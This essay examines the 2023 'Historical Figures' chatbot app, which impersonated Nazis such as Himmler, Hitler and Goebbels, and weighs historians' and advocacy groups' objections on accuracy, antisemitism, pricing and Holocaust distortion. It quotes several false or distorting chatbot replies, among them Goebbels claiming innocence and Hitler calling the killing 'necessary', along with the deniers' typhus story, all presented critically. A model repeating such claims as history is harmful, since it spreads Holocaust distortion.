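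The real Himmler had a chance to apologise to a Jew and did not take it. On the night of 20 April 1945, Norbert Masur of the World Jewish Congress's Swedish section came to an estate north of Berlin to ask him to release prisoners. With Germany about to lose the war, Himmler hoped to reach an understanding with the Western Allies, so he had reason to make a good impression. By Masur's account, he called the Jews an alien element in Germany, said he had wanted them to emigrate, and claimed the crematoria were a measure against typhus. He also thought the camps had been badly named, a remark quoted in the title of a MetaFilter discussion, *'We should have called them education camps.'* (maryr, 2017). He agreed to let 1,000 Jewish women leave the Ravensbrück camp.

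The US Holocaust Memorial Museum holds three versions of Masur's report, which is a better source than the stories of the host, Himmler's masseur Felix Kersten. Kersten did help to save Jews but, according to the MetaFilter discussion, later made up stories about saving thousands more.

Chadda was right that a realistic Himmler would lie, but the meeting does not support the kind of lie his app told. The real Himmler concealed the murders by blaming a disease, while the simulated one admitted terrible acts and feigned remorse. Chadda's defence would also excuse any answer the app gave, because any false claim could be called a political answer.

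A realistic lie might have been worse for pupils than the apology. Holocaust deniers still use the typhus story, and Makhortykh's paper for UNESCO gives a similar story, that the gas chambers were for disinfection, as an example of a false claim. A teacher can use Himmler's words to Masur because they can explain who was listening and what Himmler wanted, but the app offered no such explanation.

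### Was the accuracy warning enough?

Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told Popular Science that ChatGPT "blackboxes its sources", meaning that a reader cannot see where a claim comes from. She feared that people would lose the ability to understand how historical knowledge is constructed. "There are histories. There is no one narrative," she said, adding that single narratives belong to totalitarian states.

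The second half of this fits the app less well than the first. The app did have several narratives, since its simulated Goebbels was guilty in one chat and innocent in another. But users saw only one at a time, with no sign that the others existed and no way to choose between them.

Hidden sources matter because historians learn a lot from how a witness came to know something. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Jordan Sand describes giving his students at Georgetown University a paragraph about the 1944 Battle of Saipan from a Japanese schoolgirl's diary. The girl was in the Japanese countryside, far from the fighting, so the paragraph is also evidence of what the wartime press was telling people at home. The same exercise would fail with the simulated Himmler, because there is no witness behind its text who could have seen events or been misled by a newspaper.

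Chadda responded by pointing to the warning at the start of each chat, which told users to verify factual information. He told Motherboard that it was a way to deal with the current limits of language models. He conceded to Rolling Stone that confidence and inaccuracy were a "dangerous combination" for users who might assume the claims had sources, which is close to Babintseva's point. He was less cautious when he told Motherboard, in the interview retold by Mezha.Media, that the app let people "spit out new information about that time that otherwise wouldn't have existed". He meant this as a recommendation, but historians would consider such information fabricated.

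The warning is less useful to people who don't know enough to check the answers. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington recounts asking ChatGPT when the antisemitic children's book *Der Giftpilz* was published. It named the wrong author. After she corrected it, it directed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, and she confirmed that the mention was real. In a later session, it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

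Waddington finds these tools useful, and they have led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed. But she caught the errors because she already knew the material, and she concludes that only the people who least need the tool can see its failures. Chadda's warning left schoolchildren to spot the errors themselves.

He also expected the problem to be temporary, and in January 2023 was "super optimistic" that within a year or so "the inaccurate stuff will completely go away". Waddington, who has used generative AI for research for two and a half years, began in about the spring of 2024, after that year had passed.

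### Would a chat with Hitler help antisemites?

Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, asked whether neo-Nazis would come to the app for "a dialogue with Adolf Hitler". According to The Daily Wire, he also objected that the app listed Simon Wiesenthal, a Holocaust survivor who spent decades tracking down Nazi fugitives, alongside Nazis. "Don't mix and match," he said. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, feared that pretend conversations with Hitler would give bigots material. Zane Cooper thought it "insanely irresponsible" to build a Hitler chatbot when sympathy for Nazis was growing.

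Chadda pointed to his output filter. JNS reported that he told Motherboard he did not want to show users racist or hateful replies, which could harm students, especially if a figure directed the hatred at them. That is a reasonable answer to the danger of a Jewish child receiving abuse from a simulated Goebbels. It does little about the danger Rabbi Cooper raised, because a neo-Nazi could still enjoy a polite conversation with Hitler. The filter had also let through the simulated Hitler's claim that the killing was "necessary".

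No report from January 2023 describes neo-Nazis flocking to the app, so this objection was a prediction. The app's simulated Hitler, who called the murder of the Jews a terrible mistake, would probably have disappointed them. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Popular Science that the choice of characters seemed "more designed to generate news" than to give anyone a direct experience of Hitler.

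ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based exchanges with a trained chatbot durably weakened people's belief in these theories and made them more favourable towards Jews. The finding makes it harder to dismiss the worry that a Hitler persona could strengthen antisemitic beliefs, though that doesn't mean it would be as effective.

### Could a simulated Nazi be both accurate and harmless?

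In one interview, Zane Cooper complained both that the app's antisemites were too apologetic and that a Hitler chatbot was dangerous. Both complaints are fair, but fixing the first would worsen the second, because a chatbot faithful to Hitler's testament of April 1945 would blame the Jews for the war and threaten them with punishment. A stricter filter against such hate speech would fill more of the conversation with invented remorse.

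Chadda told Motherboard that it was "important to know what the figure might have said", but that he also had to keep the figures from directing slurs at users. "I haven't found that balance yet," he said, adding that he was working on the app alone and on the side.

There may have been no balance to find, at least on the subject people most wanted to raise. A pupil might ask the simulated Himmler whether he regrets what he did to the Jews. If he says yes, the answer is false. If he defends the killing, as he did at Posen, the answer is true to life but hateful. If he blames typhus, as he did with Masur, it is also true to life but repeats a deniers' argument. An error message avoids these problems but teaches the pupil nothing. More computing power or a better model would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from letting Himmler speak for himself with nobody there to contradict him.

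### Charging for Hitler and admitting nine-year-olds

Critics mocked the price of chatting with the simulated Hitler more than they argued against it. Zane Cooper called the pricing "definitely a conscious monetization strategy". Chadda replied that he had costs to cover and was rethinking the prices.

The costs were real, but a reply from Hitler cost Chadda about as much as an equally long one from Jesus, for whom users paid a tenth of the price. His costs explain why he charged at all and leave the difference unexplained. The likeliest explanation is demand: Hitler was the second name, after Jesus, in Chadda's own announcement of the app. (Goebbels was free, so he was not simply charging more for Nazis.)

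Reporters quoted no specific reply from the developer to complaints about the age rating of nine and up, though the rating fit his plans to reach elementary and middle school pupils. Makhortykh advises teachers to consider their students' age and maturity before using AI on this subject, and to teach the history first. He also cites the IHRA's warning about simulation and role play, that some young people become excited by the power and even the "glamour" of the Nazis. The warning is about pupils who imagine themselves taking part in the events, so it applies less directly to a pupil interviewing Himmler, but the same attraction could arise in a private chat.

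### The case for talking to the dead

Chadda remembered being bored by reading about history and wanted to spare children that. EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) quotes a similar argument from Rogoff, one of the people behind a film with companion chatbots. Rogoff compared the chatbots with video games, saying that young people pay more attention when they can take part. Some educators, however, told EdSurge's reporter they worried that pupils would spend less time with historical source material.

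Interviewing someone in character is an old teaching method, as Education Week (2023) pointed out in an article on persona chatbots. Actors at living-history museums answer questions in character every day, but they have usually studied the part and can step out of it when a child needs a straight answer.

Education Week's reporters tried a simulated Barack Obama on another company's platform. It said that schools had "botched" the introduction of the Common Core, a set of shared American school standards, and that it "didn't help kids learn". The real Obama had not expressed that view, though many people online hold it. As with the simulated Himmler, the error was to attribute to one man what others had written about the subject. Education Week concluded that such chatbots were good for teaching about AI but not yet very good for finding accurate information.

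A class could defensibly have used Historical Figures to look for errors. Students could read Himmler's Posen speech, question the simulated Himmler and list everything the chatbot got wrong. Makhortykh recommends a similar exercise, in which students closely read AI-generated text about a well-known episode to find what it simplifies or distorts. But the exercise needs a teacher who knows the material, and Chadda was offering the app to anyone with an iPhone.

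Educators with more resources continued to pursue the idea. In March 2023, Salman Khan's online school, Khan Academy, announced an AI tutor that could speak as historical and literary figures. In a talk that spring, Khan described a student asking the simulated Jay Gatsby why he keeps looking at the green light. The example was well chosen because Gatsby exists only in a novel that the student can check, and he has no real victims. The makers of Hello History, a rival to Chadda's app, also sought school customers. Shakirov's announcement of its second version offered teachers a web edition with class management and characters to suit their curriculum.

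### Other ways to build it

The simplest change would have been to remove the perpetrators, and Rabbi Cooper's remark about mixing and matching suggests this. OpenAI later took a similar approach to customised versions of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, in early 2024 it typically did not allow imitations of real people, especially those who had committed genocide, although Adolf GPT had got through. Removal would have ended the argument about Hitler's price and Himmler's remorse. But Chadda would have had to decide which of the 20,000 people to remove, and removing only the Nazis would have left Ford in the app.

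The app could also have answered in the third person. If a user asked whether Himmler was sorry, it could have replied that he left no sign of remorse and then described the Posen speech. A narrator can quote a hateful sentence and call it hateful, or repeat a lie and explain why it is false, so accuracy and decency no longer conflict. The chatbot in the ADL study relied on facts in this way, and Makhortykh sees a place in education for "informed, fact-based chatbot discussions".

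However, chatbots can get history wrong even when they are not impersonating Nazis. Makhortykh reports that ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", a supposed campaign of mass murder in rivers and lakes, and that Google's Bard made up quotations from witnesses.

The remedy for that is to quote documents. *Conversational Interaction with Historical Figures* describes a system that retrieves passages from a collection of texts. Its designers used the system as a starting point for interviews with four academic experts. They acknowledged that such chatbots sometimes attribute statements to people who never made them, and suggested telling users clearly how the system works. The USC Shoah Foundation, which collects survivors' testimony, goes further in its Dimensions in Testimony project. Visitors ask a survivor on a screen questions, and the software picks the most suitable answer from those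 the survivor recorded in advance, so it can choose the wrong recording but cannot invent a sentence.

For Himmler, such a system would have the Posen speech and other documents, but no answer from him to a question about regret, and the honest reply would be to say so. Quotations also need commentary, as Adolf GPT showed when it read out *Mein Kampf* on request. A narrator who quoted documents and explained them would have met most of the objections to Historical Figures. The material exists. In *The Mnemonic Paradox* (2026), Makhortykh writes that there has never been more high-quality information about the Holocaust and that the difficulty is getting it to audiences. Changing a name in a prompt was quick, but assembling and checking sources for 20,000 people was far beyond one man's side project.

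### Was it Holocaust distortion?

The UNESCO paper discusses the app under the heading "Producing fake historical evidence", as an example of AI that people have "manipulated to rehabilitate and glorify Nazi ideology". Its next example is a fake recording of the actor Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*, which circulated on the forum 4chan. Somebody faked that recording on purpose, whereas most of the published Nazi chats seem to have come from people asking ordinary questions, and the simulated Nazis replied with contrition. The paper's statement that the app made false claims about Goebbels's innocence is better supported.

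Whether those claims count as Holocaust distortion depends on the definition. The paper defines distortion as "intentional efforts" to excuse the Holocaust or play down its impact, and gives obscuring responsibility for the genocide as one example. The wording comes largely from a definition that the IHRA adopted in 2013. Read literally, this definition does not cover the app, because nothing suggests that Chadda wanted to excuse the Nazis, and it would be strange to attribute such an intention to GPT-3.

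The IHRA's later guide is more flexible. It says that some distortion "results from lack of awareness" and that museums may distort history unwittingly. It adds that any kind of distortion can legitimize more dangerous forms of hate "regardless of the motivations". On this reading, one can judge a reply by its content without considering its author's motives.

By that standard, the simulated Goebbels's claim to have opposed all violence against Jews is distortion, because it hides his responsibility. So is the simulated Hitler's claim that the Jews had posed a threat, since the IHRA's list includes blaming Jews for their own genocide. The simulated Himmler's regret is harder to classify. He admitted that the crime had happened and that he had commanded the men who committed it, but his feelings were invented. "Fabrication" describes that better, though his claim that things had gone further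 than he intended plays down his guilt.

The OECD's register of AI incidents classed the app as an incident, a label for cases where harm has occurred. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, was that the app's replies had harmed communities by spreading "extremist and false narratives". The OECD warns readers not to take the register as its official view. The entry identifies no one the app harmed. Most of the outrage was about simulated Nazis who sounded too apologetic, so the entry's emphasis on extremism is also odd.

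### What became of the app?

Chadda said he was working on accuracy and reconsidering his prices, but there is little evidence of what he changed. Popular Science found the app still on sale in late January 2023. AppFollow's copy of the store listing dates the last update to 8 March 2023 but includes no release notes. The description still advertised more than 20,000 figures, but Hitler may or may not have been among them, because removing every Nazi would barely have changed the total.

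The listing has three reviews, averaging three stars out of five. Chadda announced that an Android version was "coming soon", but it is unclear whether he released one. The 2024 UNESCO paper says the app "allows users to chat" with prominent Nazis, but this passage relies on press reports from January 2023, so it doesn't show that the app was still running in 2024. It is not known when the app left the store, or whether Apple or Chadda removed it.
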